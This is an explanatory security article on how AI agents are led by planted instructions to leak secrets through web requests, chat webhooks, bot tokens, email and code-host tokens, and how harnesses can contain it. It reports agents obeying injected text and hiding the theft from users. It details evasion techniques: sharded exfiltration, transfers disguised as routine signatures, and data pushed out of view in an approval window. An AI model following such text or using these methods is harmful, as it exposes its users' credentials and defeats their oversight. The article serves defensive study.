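# How AI agents leak data through network and messaging credentials, and how to contain it

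## Background: agents, credentials and the conditions for a leak

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It reads some text, picks an action such as opening a file or fetching a web page, reads the result and picks the next action. People use agents to work on private material such as source code, email and customer records, and the agents also read text from strangers while doing so. Sometimes that text contains instructions. If the model follows them and the agent can send data out, the private material can end up with whoever wrote the text.

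Security researchers use "exfiltration" to mean the delivery of private data to someone not entitled to it. "Egress" covers any data that leaves the agent's environment for an outside system, including exfiltration, and much of it is wanted. An agent that works unattended has to tell somebody when it finishes or gets stuck, so its owner gives it access to a chat channel or a mailbox. The agent can often send a stolen password through the same channel it uses for status messages.

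### How an agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works. Ordinary software called the harness surrounds the model. It builds the prompt, the text the model works from, out of general instructions, a list of tools, a note on the current folder and the sandbox (the limits on files and network), and the user's request. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the command shell and a command to run in it. Because the model cannot run anything itself, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and submits the full prompt to the model again. One request can take hundreds of these rounds, ending when the model writes a message with no tool call.

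A web page that the agent fetched in round three is normally still part of the model's input in round thirty, when the model is choosing what to do with a file of passwords. Sandboxes also don't always cover every tool. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

The workspace is the set of files, processes and environment variables that the agent can read or change. Developers often keep secrets in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A credential is a secret that lets its holder act on a service. Examples include the API key that a program presents when it calls an online service and the token that lets a bot post in a chat. A webhook, a web address that accepts a posted message and delivers it to a service such as a chat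 channel, can also be a credential, because anyone who knows the address can post to it. The service checks only the secret, so it accepts the same request whether the agent is doing its owner's work or a stranger's.

An imaginary triage agent works for a small team that maintains a public software project, where anyone with an account can file a ticket about a bug. Every night, with nobody watching, the agent reads the new tickets and the web pages they link to, looks for the relevant code in the team's private repository, and posts a summary to the team's chat channel through a webhook. Its workspace also contains an API key for another service.

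### One stream of text

A model may follow instructions in a bug report because it does not reliably distinguish instructions by where they came from. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but that they have this weakness. The model's input is a single sequence of tokens, the numbers that stand for words and pieces of words, and it contains both the team's instructions and the stranger's ticket.

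Harnesses label each item in a prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. But the labels are themselves part of the model's input, like the text they describe. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. A language model enforces no such separation between data and commands. It only predicts the next token from the text so far, and David C concludes that there may never be an equivalent fix.

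Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models represent role labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on the activations. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool label, where a command hidden in a web page would arrive. Across four models, the classifier still rated the text 76 to 88 percent likely to be the user's, and never more than 20 percent likely to be a tool's. The text's style affected the rating more than its label did. A plain statement that the text came from the user also outweighed the label to a degree, and agents obeyed planted commands more often when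 the classifier rated them more likely to be the user's. The four models were of moderate size, and the largest commercial ones may distinguish the roles more clearly.

There is also a proof that some confusion is unavoidable, though it establishes less than it might seem to. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an ideal guesser who sees one internal representation and must decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the guesser's lowest possible error rate is

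½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the two never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 even the best guesser is wrong once in a hundred times. For single words the overlap is certain, since "send" has the same starting vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper representations, which depend on context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one.

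From this, and from the fact that finite training cannot cover every way of encoding a message, they derive that nothing inside the model can guarantee that decisions such as authorising a tool call depend only on the meaning of untrusted text, never on its encoding. Such a guarantee would not by itself make a model safe, since a model that obeyed every planted command in every encoding would satisfy it. The theorem also gives no failure rate, and rates have changed. In an evaluation that Willison discussed in August 2026, none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code, its coding agent. It is more useful for containment that the theorem does not apply where software outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

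*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even if instructions are perfectly separated from data, an agent that follows no outside instruction can still go wrong when hostile data ends up in the arguments of a tool call.

### Indirect prompt injection

Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. In most early examples, people typed tricks into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker need not be the user. They coined the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker plants in content the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code library.

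They tested the idea on a mock assistant built on GPT-4, with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open. In one Bing session, hidden text on the page told the model to find out the user's real name but not how to do it. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, asked what he did for a living and whether he wrote under his own name, and later offered him a link to an exclusive website, with his name scrambled at the end of the link. Clicking it would have sent his name to the site's owner. In the mock email client, a planted message made the assistant forward that message to people in the address book.

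These were demonstrations without success rates, and the mock assistant could reach only prepared content. The Bing attack also needed a person to click, whereas an attack on the triage agent does not, because the agent can make web requests itself. The planted text has also changed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real attacks as closer to social engineering, which gives people a plausible reason to comply, than to direct orders to ignore earlier instructions.

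### The lethal trifecta

Planted instructions can lead an agent to steal data only when the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025.

The theft fails if any one of these conditions is missing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide that builds on Willison's idea, illustrates this with an email assistant. A spam message contains an instruction to gather the contents of the inbox and mail them to the attacker. If the assistant opens mail only from trusted senders, the instruction never enters the prompt. If it runs in a test environment with no real mail, the attacker gets nothing of value. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, the gathered mail does not reach the attacker.

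The triage agent meets all three conditions, and each would cost something to remove.

| Condition | Where the triage agent meets it | What removing it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It can read the private repository and the API key | Summaries could no longer point to the relevant private code |
| Untrusted content | It reads public tickets and the web pages they link to | Almost everything: strangers' tickets are the job |
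| External communication | It posts to the chat channel and requests web pages | The team would need another way to get the summary, and the agent could not follow links |

Requesting a web page counts as communication because the request sends the page's address to a server, and an address can contain data. Willison also lists loading an image and providing a link for someone to click as outbound routes. He considers communication, the third condition, generally the easiest to remove, and that seems right for the triage agent.

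Security researchers and attackers have both used tickets in this way. Willison describes an August 2025 demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs sent a support request that became a ticket in a company's issue tracker. When a developer asked the coding tool Cursor to look at the ticket, the agent searched the repository for a login token and sent it to an outside address, at least some of the time. According to AgentWiki's *Lethal Trifecta*, an attacker used the title of a GitHub issue to hijack a triage bot at Cline, another AI coding tool, then stole the credentials for publishing Cline's software and released a malicious version.

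The trifecta tests only for data theft. An agent with no outbound channel can still delete files on a stranger's instructions, so Meta widened the third condition to include changing state. Meta's rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three properties within one session. Counting by session is less reliable if the agent keeps a memory, because a session that reads no tickets may still use text saved from a ticket in an earlier session. Greshake and colleagues had their mock assistant store planted text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to consult the notes, and then the text took effect again.

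### Confinement and the confused deputy

Data leaks and misused authority were problems long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. A program that computes wrong answers leaves evidence, but Lampson observed that one that leaks data generally does not.

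Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with obvious ones, such as writing a file where the program's owner can find it or sending a message to another process. The owner must also receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel. The program can even vary its load on the machine so that another program reads the slowdowns as a signal. He called this a covert channel, one that was not intended to carry information at all. Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop every leak, but he judged that rule quite impractical.

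For channels that must stay open, he proposed masking, in which the customer, not the confined program, determines what goes into them. The customer works out the bill from the vendor's published prices, and the program can only accept or refuse it. A weaker measure, a fixed format for bills, cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The triage agent's nightly summary is like a bill in that somebody outside has to receive it, and a separate notifier is used to send it for the same reason.

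Lampson's program was designed to serve its owner, whereas the triage agent has honest developers and is subverted by text in a ticket. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a closer case. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

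No part of the system had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both its user and its own permission, and could not specify which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the web-reading agent as a deputy of this kind. Hardy's compiler mixed up whose authority it was using, whereas the agent can mistake a page's instructions for its user's, because both arrive in the same text. Hardy's remedy only partly applies, since a capability could restrict where the triage agent posts but not what it posts. David C goes further and calls language models inherently confusable, so that designers can only limit the damage.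 He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. If this rule were applied strictly, the triage agent would lose access to the private repository as soon as it opened a public ticket.

### The threat model

The attacker here can write content that the agent will read, but has no access to the agent's machine, accounts or code. To reach the triage agent, the attacker can file a ticket or publish a page that a ticket links to. The attacker may also run a web server that logs incoming requests and hold ordinary accounts on public services. Lan and colleagues assume much the same attacker, who controls web content and doesn't need to know the agent's instructions, but cannot intercept the user's encrypted traffic or insert messages into the chat. Filing a ticket takes little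 effort and the agent runs every night, so an attack that usually fails can be worth repeating.

The attack succeeds when private data reaches the attacker, even if the morning summary looks normal. An API key posted in the team's own channel is egress, and it becomes exfiltration only if someone not entitled to the key can read the channel. Dishonest employees and intruders who already control the machine are a different problem.

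An attacker who starts with no access may still gain some later. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a malicious helper program to fetch files before running the tests. If the agent complies, the attacker's code runs inside the workspace and can read any credential there without relying further on the model.

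## From planted text to an outbound request

A stranger files a ticket with the small team's project, reporting a crash and linking to a page about it. The page contains an ordinary crash report and an instruction for any AI agent that reads it, hidden in a description field that browsers do not display. By morning, the triage agent has written an accurate summary of the night's tickets, but it has also sent the API key from its workspace to the stranger's web server, which logged it. The leak takes several steps, and at nearly every one, some part of the system could have stopped it with the right information.

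### One leak, step by step

The agent first fetches the page. To block a hostile page, the fetching tool would have to identify it before anyone has read it. The site's reputation is a weak guide because, as Lan and colleagues point out, an attacker can plant text on a respectable site through an advertising network or a user's post. Hostile text can also reach the agent without anyone requesting the page, because many assistants preview links that come up in a conversation and put the page's title and description into the prompt. Lan and colleagues call an attack by this route implicit prompt injection, because the user neither requests nor sees the hostile text.

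The harness then adds the page to the prompt. It could leave out fields that no human reader would see, or screen the text with a classifier that looks for planted instructions, including disguised ones. OpenAI reports that such classifiers do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Rahman and Kim (2026) had more success in *The Framing Gap*. They planted instructions to leak a token in pages that an agent had to summarise, and asked a separate model only whether each page contained a request to disclose, sign, encode or transmit a secret. The model flagged all 80 hostile pages and no clean ones. But they wrote the model's prompt with these attacks in mind, and they call the result an upper bound.

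Next the model treats the planted instruction as part of its task. To refuse, it would have to distinguish the page's instructions from the team's, which models do unreliably. Wording matters a lot. Rahman and Kim gave their agent a policy against sending the token anywhere except one trusted host. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, never leaked the token under ten kinds of openly worded attack. When they presented the same transfer as a routine detail, such as a signature that every summary had to carry, it leaked the token in 40 percent of trials. In a separate run, removing the policy raised the leak rate only from 32 to 38 percent. The policy had apparently done little, because the model did not treat adding a signature as disclosing a secret.

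The key is still in a file, so the model calls a tool to read it. In a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI describes, an email about a company restructuring contained instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address in another message and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request. The file tool or the operating system can block the read if somebody has decided in advance that the task does not require the file, but the rule has to cover every way of reaching the file. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls a written request not to read secrets "a preference, not enforcement". The harness enforces its own deny rules, but they cover only its file tools and the shell commands it recognises. Programs that the agent starts also inherit any secrets in its environment variables.

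*I-HITL* (2026) describes a test that uses this gap. A user asks Claude Code to fix a bug and push the fix to the project's usual repository. The bug ticket includes a planted demand for a release report containing a deployment token. The settings block the file-reading tool from accessing the token but leave the shell available, and the planted text suggests the shell as a fallback.

Once the key is in its input, the model writes a tool call, such as a web request that sends the key to the stranger's server as a parameter. At this point the model could still check whether the destination is entitled to the data, but only if it has a trustworthy record of the right destination. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents submit passwords to phishing pages. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini leaked in 71.9 percent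 of phishing cases. When the researchers gave it the official domain and told it to compare, it leaked in 22.4 percent.

Software can prevent the leak until the harness executes the call, because no data leaves the workspace before then. A check on the destination needs a list of permitted hosts. It would not stop the push in *I-HITL*, which goes to a repository the user chose. If that repository is public, the attacker can read the token there. A check on the content has to recognise the key in any form. In Rahman and Kim's tests, a filter that searched for the exact token missed it every time GPT-4o sent it backwards. If the harness records where values come from, software can also check a value's origin, whatever form the value takes.

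OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a different check on web addresses. Before the agent loads an address automatically, ChatGPT looks for that exact address in an index of public pages, which a crawler compiled without access to users' conversations. An address the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a user's secret. If the address is missing from the index, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

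The stranger's server returns an ordinary page, the model continues with the tickets, and the team reads a normal summary. Someone who checked the tool calls or the network log could discover the theft and revoke the key, but the stranger would still have a copy.

Some attacks skip steps or add them. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) hid data-stealing code in repositories so that it ran during the agent's normal work, without the model having to follow any instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks known incidents into stages, with three in the 2023 Bing attack and up to five in later ones.

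### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues at eBay measured the chain from the network side. They built an assistant that previews links and ran it on qwen2.5:7b, a small model that anyone can download. The user always asked it to summarise a page, and the model's prompt contained a made-up secret. One server produced hostile pages, while another acted as the attacker's server and logged every request it received. The planted text presented the theft as a connectivity check that the assistant had to make before answering.

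They put this text in four places: the page's title, its description field, its body and the text of a link. The agent reached the page directly or through up to three redirects. The instruction asked for the secret in a single request or split over four. Each of the 16 combinations had 30 runs, 480 in all. Their main measure was

P(egress) = runs in which at least one request reached the attacker's server ÷ all runs.

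The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs with planted text, or 88.1 percent. It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the planted text caused the requests.

A request that reaches the server need not contain the secret. For that they defined

Leak@k = runs in which at least one of the first k requests contains sensitive data ÷ all runs,

where any fragment of the secret counts. The results by place, averaged over direct and redirected delivery, were as follows.

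| Place of the planted text | P(egress), single request | P(egress), split | Leak@1, single request | Leak@1, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 100% | 87% | 97% | 18% |
| Description field | 97% | 65% | 90% | 13% |
| Body | 100% | 80% | 100% | 23% |
| Link text | 100% | 77% | 100% | 50% |

Redirects made almost no difference. Attacks that used a single request almost always succeeded, wherever the text was planted. The agent contacted the attacker in 88 percent of the 480 runs, but its first request contained detected sensitive data in only about 61 percent. The split runs account for most of that gap.

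### Checking the final answer

In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the agent leaked the secret only through network requests, and its final answer was harmless. A safety check that reads only the final answer would have passed these runs, because the theft happens in a tool call before the model writes the message the user sees.

The exact share will vary with the model and the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also get a reply that hid it from the user. When the agent took the action, its reply also met the contest's concealment test in roughly 24 to 53 percent of runs, depending on the model. These figures are not directly comparable with Lan and colleagues', because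 the contest's test was stricter, with some scenarios also requiring a false explanation, and its harmful actions went beyond data theft. Still, agents in the contest often gave something away in their replies, but not consistently enough for a user to rely on it.

Checking only the final output can also miss leaks in systems of several cooperating agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined 4,979 runs with older models such as GPT-4o. Private data appeared in the final output in 27.2 percent of runs. The share rose to 68.9 percent when the count included messages between agents and shared memory, so an output check alone would have missed the exposure in 41.7 percent of all runs. Much of this data only passed from one agent to another, which is not egress, but any of those agents with an outbound tool could have sent it on.

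A better test checks the network traffic and the conversation separately. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of coding agents, a mock server monitors outbound requests, and a second model judges from the transcript whether the agent warned the user or refused. The results should be kept separate because an agent can warn its user about a page after it has already sent the data.

### Splitting the secret

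Lan and colleagues call the split variant sharded exfiltration. The agent cuts the secret into four numbered pieces and sends each in its own request, and the attacker's server reassembles them. A filter that inspects requests one at a time finds only a few characters in each, which could pass for routine usage data. Splitting is less reliable because the agent has to keep track of the pieces over several tool calls. The agent contacted the server in 77 percent of split runs, compared with 99 percent with a single request.

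They report that splitting reduced Leak@1 from 0.967 to 0.263 and Leak@3 from 0.967 to 0.158. The two reduced figures are inconsistent with their own definition. If the first request in a run leaks, then the first three requests include a leak, so Leak@3 can never be lower than Leak@1. Either one of the numbers is wrong or their program computed something other than the published formula.

The fall in Leak@1 is also hard to interpret. Any fragment counts, so a split attack that works should score on its first request, just as an unsplit one does. Perhaps the detector missed short pieces, in which case splitting is an effective disguise. Or perhaps the agent sent requests with no piece of the secret in them, and the attack failed. The completion rate, which is the share of runs in which all four pieces arrived, would help to decide between these explanations, but Lan and colleagues define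 it without giving a value. Their worked example also omits the last four characters of a 20-character key, because it sends only four pieces of four characters each.

Splitting may still be useful to an attacker, but the study does not establish how often the attacker gets a usable key. Rahman and Kim could not test this either, because their agent takes only one action per run.

### Which defences stopped the requests

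Lan and colleagues then added defences one at a time to a version of the attack that had always worked. This version used planted text in the page body, direct delivery and a single request. They ran each condition 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted a request | Runs with egress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiter tags | 100% | 100% |
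| Hardened prompt and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Suspicious-address filter | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of them | 0% | 0% |

The hardened system prompt told the model to treat web content as data and follow only the user. Delimiter tags marked where outside content began and ended, with a note that everything between them was untrusted. The tags had no effect by themselves. Adding them to the hardened prompt lowered the number of runs with egress from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

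The allowlist let the agent contact only four named domains. The model was deceived as thoroughly as it had been with no defence, and the agent tried to reach the attacker in all 30 runs. The software blocked every attempt, so no data leaked. That result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list. A real attacker may find a way to send data through a domain that is on it.

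The results for the three filters are harder to believe. The filters act when the harness executes a call, and the study describes nothing that would have revealed them to the model, so the model should have attempted the theft as often as it did with no defence. Instead, the attempt rate fell to 83.3, 23.3 and 0 percent. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret, and that it avoids random-looking values when the entropy filter is active. But a model cannot react to a filter it has no information about. And if it had reformatted the secret enough to evade the keyword filter, some of those requests should have reached the attacker, yet none did.

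The filters also fit the experiment suspiciously well. The address filter blocks any path containing "collect", which appears in the example attacker address. The keyword filter blocks "secret" and "api_key", and the example key contains both. The entropy filter measures how varied the characters in a string are and blocks values above 4.0 bits per character. But the example key scores about 3.85, so if the test used that key, the filter should have let it through. The results for the prompt defences and the allowlist are consistent with how those defences work. Someone should rerun the filter tests before anybody relies on their results.

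### Beyond one small model

Lan and colleagues' setup favours the attacker in other ways. The model is small, its system prompt gives little beyond the format for tool calls, and the secret is already in the prompt, so the agent never has to find and open a file. But the planted text is crude. Lan and colleagues suspect their rates understate the danger to larger models, because a model that follows instructions better should also follow planted ones better.

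That argument leaves out training against such attacks, and later measurements do not support it as a general rule. Rahman and Kim used the same qwen2.5:7b and the same request to summarise a page, but added an explicit policy protecting the token. The model leaked the token in 10 percent of trials when the attack was worded openly and in 62.5 percent when it was disguised. So even for one small model, the rate depends heavily on the wording of the attack and the software around the model. GPT-4o leaked less often than the small model under both kinds of attack, and the ChatGPT product leaked in none of 48 trials.

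An average over wordings can understate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Across five rewordings of the signature trick, GPT-4o's leak rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 52 percent. An attacker who tried any three of the five versions would succeed about 96 percent of the time.

Ahmed and colleagues provide the closest comparison on 2026 models, scoring leaks from a log of the data that agents submit. In their inbox test, the agent holds made-up account details and sorts email, including one message that links to a phishing page. Nobody asks it to sign in anywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each leaked in 1.8 percent of phishing cases, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.4 percent and GPT-5.6-luna in 20.3 percent. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, leaked in 40.1 percent. When the user supplied the link and asked for a sign-in, leak rates across the seven models ran from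 19.9 to 76.7 percent.

These figures also need qualification. A phishing page misrepresents who will receive the data, whereas the page in the Silent Egress experiment contains an explicit instruction to send it. Some of the low inbox rates also reflect inaction, since Opus 4.8 did not carry out 88.3 percent of the legitimate requests in that test. The benchmark also counts a password sent to the correct host over an unencrypted connection as a leak. In the sign-in test, Opus 4.8 did this in 90.6 percent of the relevant cases, but it leaked to misspelled domains in only 9.4 percent.

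Even the best inbox result leaves a meaningful risk for an agent that works unattended. If each hostile email had an independent 1.8 percent chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 would have about a 60 percent chance of causing at least one leak. Real attempts are probably less independent than that, since near copies of a failed email will tend to fail too.

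## What each kind of credential lets an agent send

In the leak above, the triage agent could request any web page, so the stranger needed only a server to receive the key. Other agents can't browse freely but hold a credential for chat, email or a code-hosting site, so an attacker has to get the data out through that service. How useful the credential is to the attacker depends on who chooses the destination, how much a message can carry, whether the holder can also read data, and who sees the result.

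### Misuse and theft

In misuse, the agent sends private data using a credential it holds. The request starts on the agent's own machine, so the harness, the network rules and the logs still apply to it. In theft, the credential leaks and the attacker uses it from elsewhere, where none of those controls apply. The attacker can do everything the credential permits, including things the agent had no tool for, until the credential expires or somebody revokes it.

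Suppose a harness gives its agent a single messaging tool, which posts to one channel, but the tool uses a token that is valid for the whole company's chat. The tool's restriction keeps a hijacked agent that calls it to that one channel, but an attacker who gets a copy of the token can reach all the others too.

Misuse often leads to theft, because an agent can send the credential for one service as text through another. Credentials are also often easy to find. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a small program, the MCP server, offers the model a set of tools. The security firm Trail of Bits found that many MCP servers keep long-term API keys in plain text, often in files that any user of the machine can open.

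Sometimes an attacker doesn't need the credential. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes an MCP server for WhatsApp whose connecting program accepted requests on the local machine without a password. People without access to the account could therefore send messages from it and extract files. Version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw. Moving a credential into a separate process achieves little if that process carries out every request it receives.

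### Chat webhooks and bot tokens

An incoming webhook is the narrowest of the common messaging credentials. According to Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks*, the person who installs the app picks one channel, and the resulting URL posts only there. A request cannot change the sender's name or icon. Slack answers a successful post with "ok" and does not return the message's identifier. The webhook cannot delete messages it has posted or access anything else in the channel.

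The agent can send almost any text through the webhook, though the webhook restricts where it goes. Slack cuts messages off at 40,000 characters, and Slack's *Truncating really long messages* (2018) confirms that this limit covers webhooks. An API key is rarely longer than a couple of hundred characters, so a much lower limit would still let one through. The limit matters more for bulky material such as source code, but the agent can split that across several messages.

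Discord's webhooks are slightly more powerful. According to Discord's *Webhook Resource*, a post can contain up to 2,000 characters of main text, along with files and up to ten formatted blocks. The sender can choose a new name and picture for each post. Discord documents that anyone with only the webhook's address can fetch, edit or delete its earlier messages and delete the webhook itself, but cannot move it to another channel. A thief could delete the webhook to stop a team's alerts.

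An agent with a Slack bot token names the destination in each request. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, the destination can be a public channel, a private channel that the bot has joined, or a direct message to an individual. The bot's scopes, which are the permissions somebody approved when installing it, determine what it can do. A new bot needs one additional scope to post in every public channel and another to post under a different name. Slack generally allows one message a second in each channel. With messages of the maximum length, an agent could send 2.4 million characters a minute to a single channel, enough to copy a fair-sized code repository.

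Reading messages requires separate scopes from posting them. Slack's *Legacy OAuth scopes* describes "history" scopes, which give access to the archives of channels, private channels and direct messages. One team's bot token may therefore be limited to posting, while another's can retrieve years of conversation. The two tokens look alike, so anyone assessing an agent has to check the scopes.

Developers have ordinary reasons to choose the broader credential. A Slack webhook can reply in a thread only if the developer supplies the timestamp of the original message, which the webhook doesn't return. Slack suggests getting the timestamp from message events, a search or the channel's history, all of which involve access to messages. A team that wants its nightly reports in one thread can end up giving the agent permission to read the whole channel. A Discord webhook can return the message it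 has just created and edit it later, so an agent can keep a status message up to date without a bot.

### Email, code hosts and the open web

An email account lets the agent write to any address, usually with attachments of several megabytes or more, so an attacker needs only a mailbox to receive the data. Some providers can grant permission to send without permission to read, but an account's password normally gives both. A stolen credential that can read the mailbox is especially serious because other services send their password-reset links there. Ordinary mail credentials don't restrict who the agent can write to, so software between the agent and the mail service has to enforce the restriction in Meta's example.

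A token for a code host such as GitHub can give access to one repository or to everything its owner can open. Depending on the token's permissions, an agent can use it to read code and tickets, upload files, post comments and open pull requests (proposed changes for a project to review). Everyone can see what the agent posts to a public repository, including the person who planted the instruction, while posts to a private repository are visible only to its members.

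*GitInject* (2026), which tested attacks on agents in automated GitHub workflows, includes examples of both misuse and theft. In one test, a ticket written to look like a routine diagnostic request contained instructions for Cline's agent to list the owner's private repositories in its reply. In another, text in a pull request led OpenAI's Codex to look up a git setting and leak the live GitHub token stored there. An earlier workflow step had saved the token while downloading the code, in a folder Codex could read. Changing one option stops the download step from saving the token.

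An agent with unrestricted web access needs no credential to send data out. It can contact any server, putting up to a few thousand characters in the address and far more in the body of a request. An attacker who controls the server can read the data and send further instructions in the reply, which enters the agent's prompt. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists an August 2025 attack of this type on Jules, Google's coding agent, which had no restriction on outbound connections. The researcher Johann Rehberger started with a planted instruction and gained remote control of Jules.

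| What the agent has | Who chooses the destination | What one message can carry | Does it also allow reading? | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack webhook | The installer, who picks one channel | 40,000 characters | No | Members of that channel |
| Discord webhook | The creator, who picks one channel | 2,000 characters, plus formatted blocks and files | Only the webhook's own messages | People with access to that channel |
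| Slack bot token | The agent, within the bot's scopes and memberships | 40,000 characters | Yes, with "history" scopes | Members of the chosen channel, or one person |
| Email account | The agent, which can use any address | Long text and attachments | Often | The recipients |
| Code-host token | The agent, within the repositories it may write to | Whole files | Usually | Members of a private repository, or everyone if it is public |
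| Unrestricted web requests | The agent, which can use any server | Thousands of characters in the address, far more in the body | Any public page, including the attacker's replies | Whoever runs the server |

When an attacker misuses a credential through the agent, what probably matters most is whether the agent can choose the destination. If it can't, the attacker must already be able to read messages at the fixed destination or find a way to get the data out of it. When a credential is stolen, what it can be used to read matters more. A stolen Slack bot token with history scopes can let the thief read the company's message archive, while a stolen webhook reveals nothing about the company.

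A webhook address posts to one fixed channel, but that doesn't stop the agent from using a different address. An attacker can create a webhook in their own Slack workspace and put its address in the planted text. If the agent's network rules allow any request to Slack's webhook server, the agent can post to the attacker's workspace. Even a message sent to the right channel can leak data when the chat service fetches the links in it, as Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* demonstrated with a private Slack channel.

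### What a stranger can do with a leaked webhook

*Incoming webhooks*, from the chat system Mattermost, advises users to treat a webhook's address as a secret. Anyone who obtains the address can post without an account or channel membership. Slack searches for leaked addresses and revokes them, which should help when a developer publishes one in a public repository. But Slack has no obvious way to find an address that a hijacked agent sent straight to an attacker's server.

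The thief can't read replies, but can impersonate the agent. A forged Slack post has the same name and icon as the app's real ones, so a false nightly summary would look genuine. It might link to a fake sign-in page or, on the night of an attack, report that nothing needs attention. On Discord, the thief can also post under a colleague's name and picture.

Forged posts can deceive other agents as well as people. The team might have a second agent that reads the channel each morning and assigns the bugs in the summary to developers. The team may consider this agent safe because only colleagues and their own tools post in the channel. Once the webhook leaks, a stranger can write directly into the second agent's prompt, bypassing any screening of public tickets. If that agent has a bot token, the stranger may be able to use it to reach data that the webhook didn't expose.

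The second agent was at risk even before the leak. The triage agent writes the real summaries from strangers' tickets, and it could copy an instruction planted in a ticket into a summary. Any agent that reads the channel should therefore treat the webhook's posts as untrusted text, whoever sent them.

### A chat message with a new recipient

In two demonstrations by the security company Invariant Labs in spring 2025, an agent sent private data through a service its user had deliberately connected. Both demonstrations misused the agent's access without stealing the credential.

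Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who has connected an agent, such as Cursor or Claude Desktop, to WhatsApp through a trustworthy MCP server. The user has also installed the attacker's server, which offers a harmless-looking tool for daily trivia. Every tool comes with a description that the model reads to learn how to use it. The trivia tool's description is innocent when the user approves it, but the next time the server starts, it supplies a different description, and the agent's software doesn't alert the user to the change.

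The new description instructs the model to replace the recipient of any outgoing WhatsApp message with the attacker's number, supposedly a relay that will forward it, and to add the list of recent chats as proof of identity. The attack works even if the model never calls the trivia tool, because the description is already in its prompt. When the user next asks the agent to message someone, it sends the message and the chat list to the attacker. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is now the intended recipient. Isolating the malicious server wouldn't help either, because that server never contacts WhatsApp itself.

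Cursor asked the user to approve the message, but its window showed a bare phone number, which few people would check, and what seemed to be a one-word greeting. A long run of spaces had pushed the stolen data out of view to the right, and the window hid its scroll bar.

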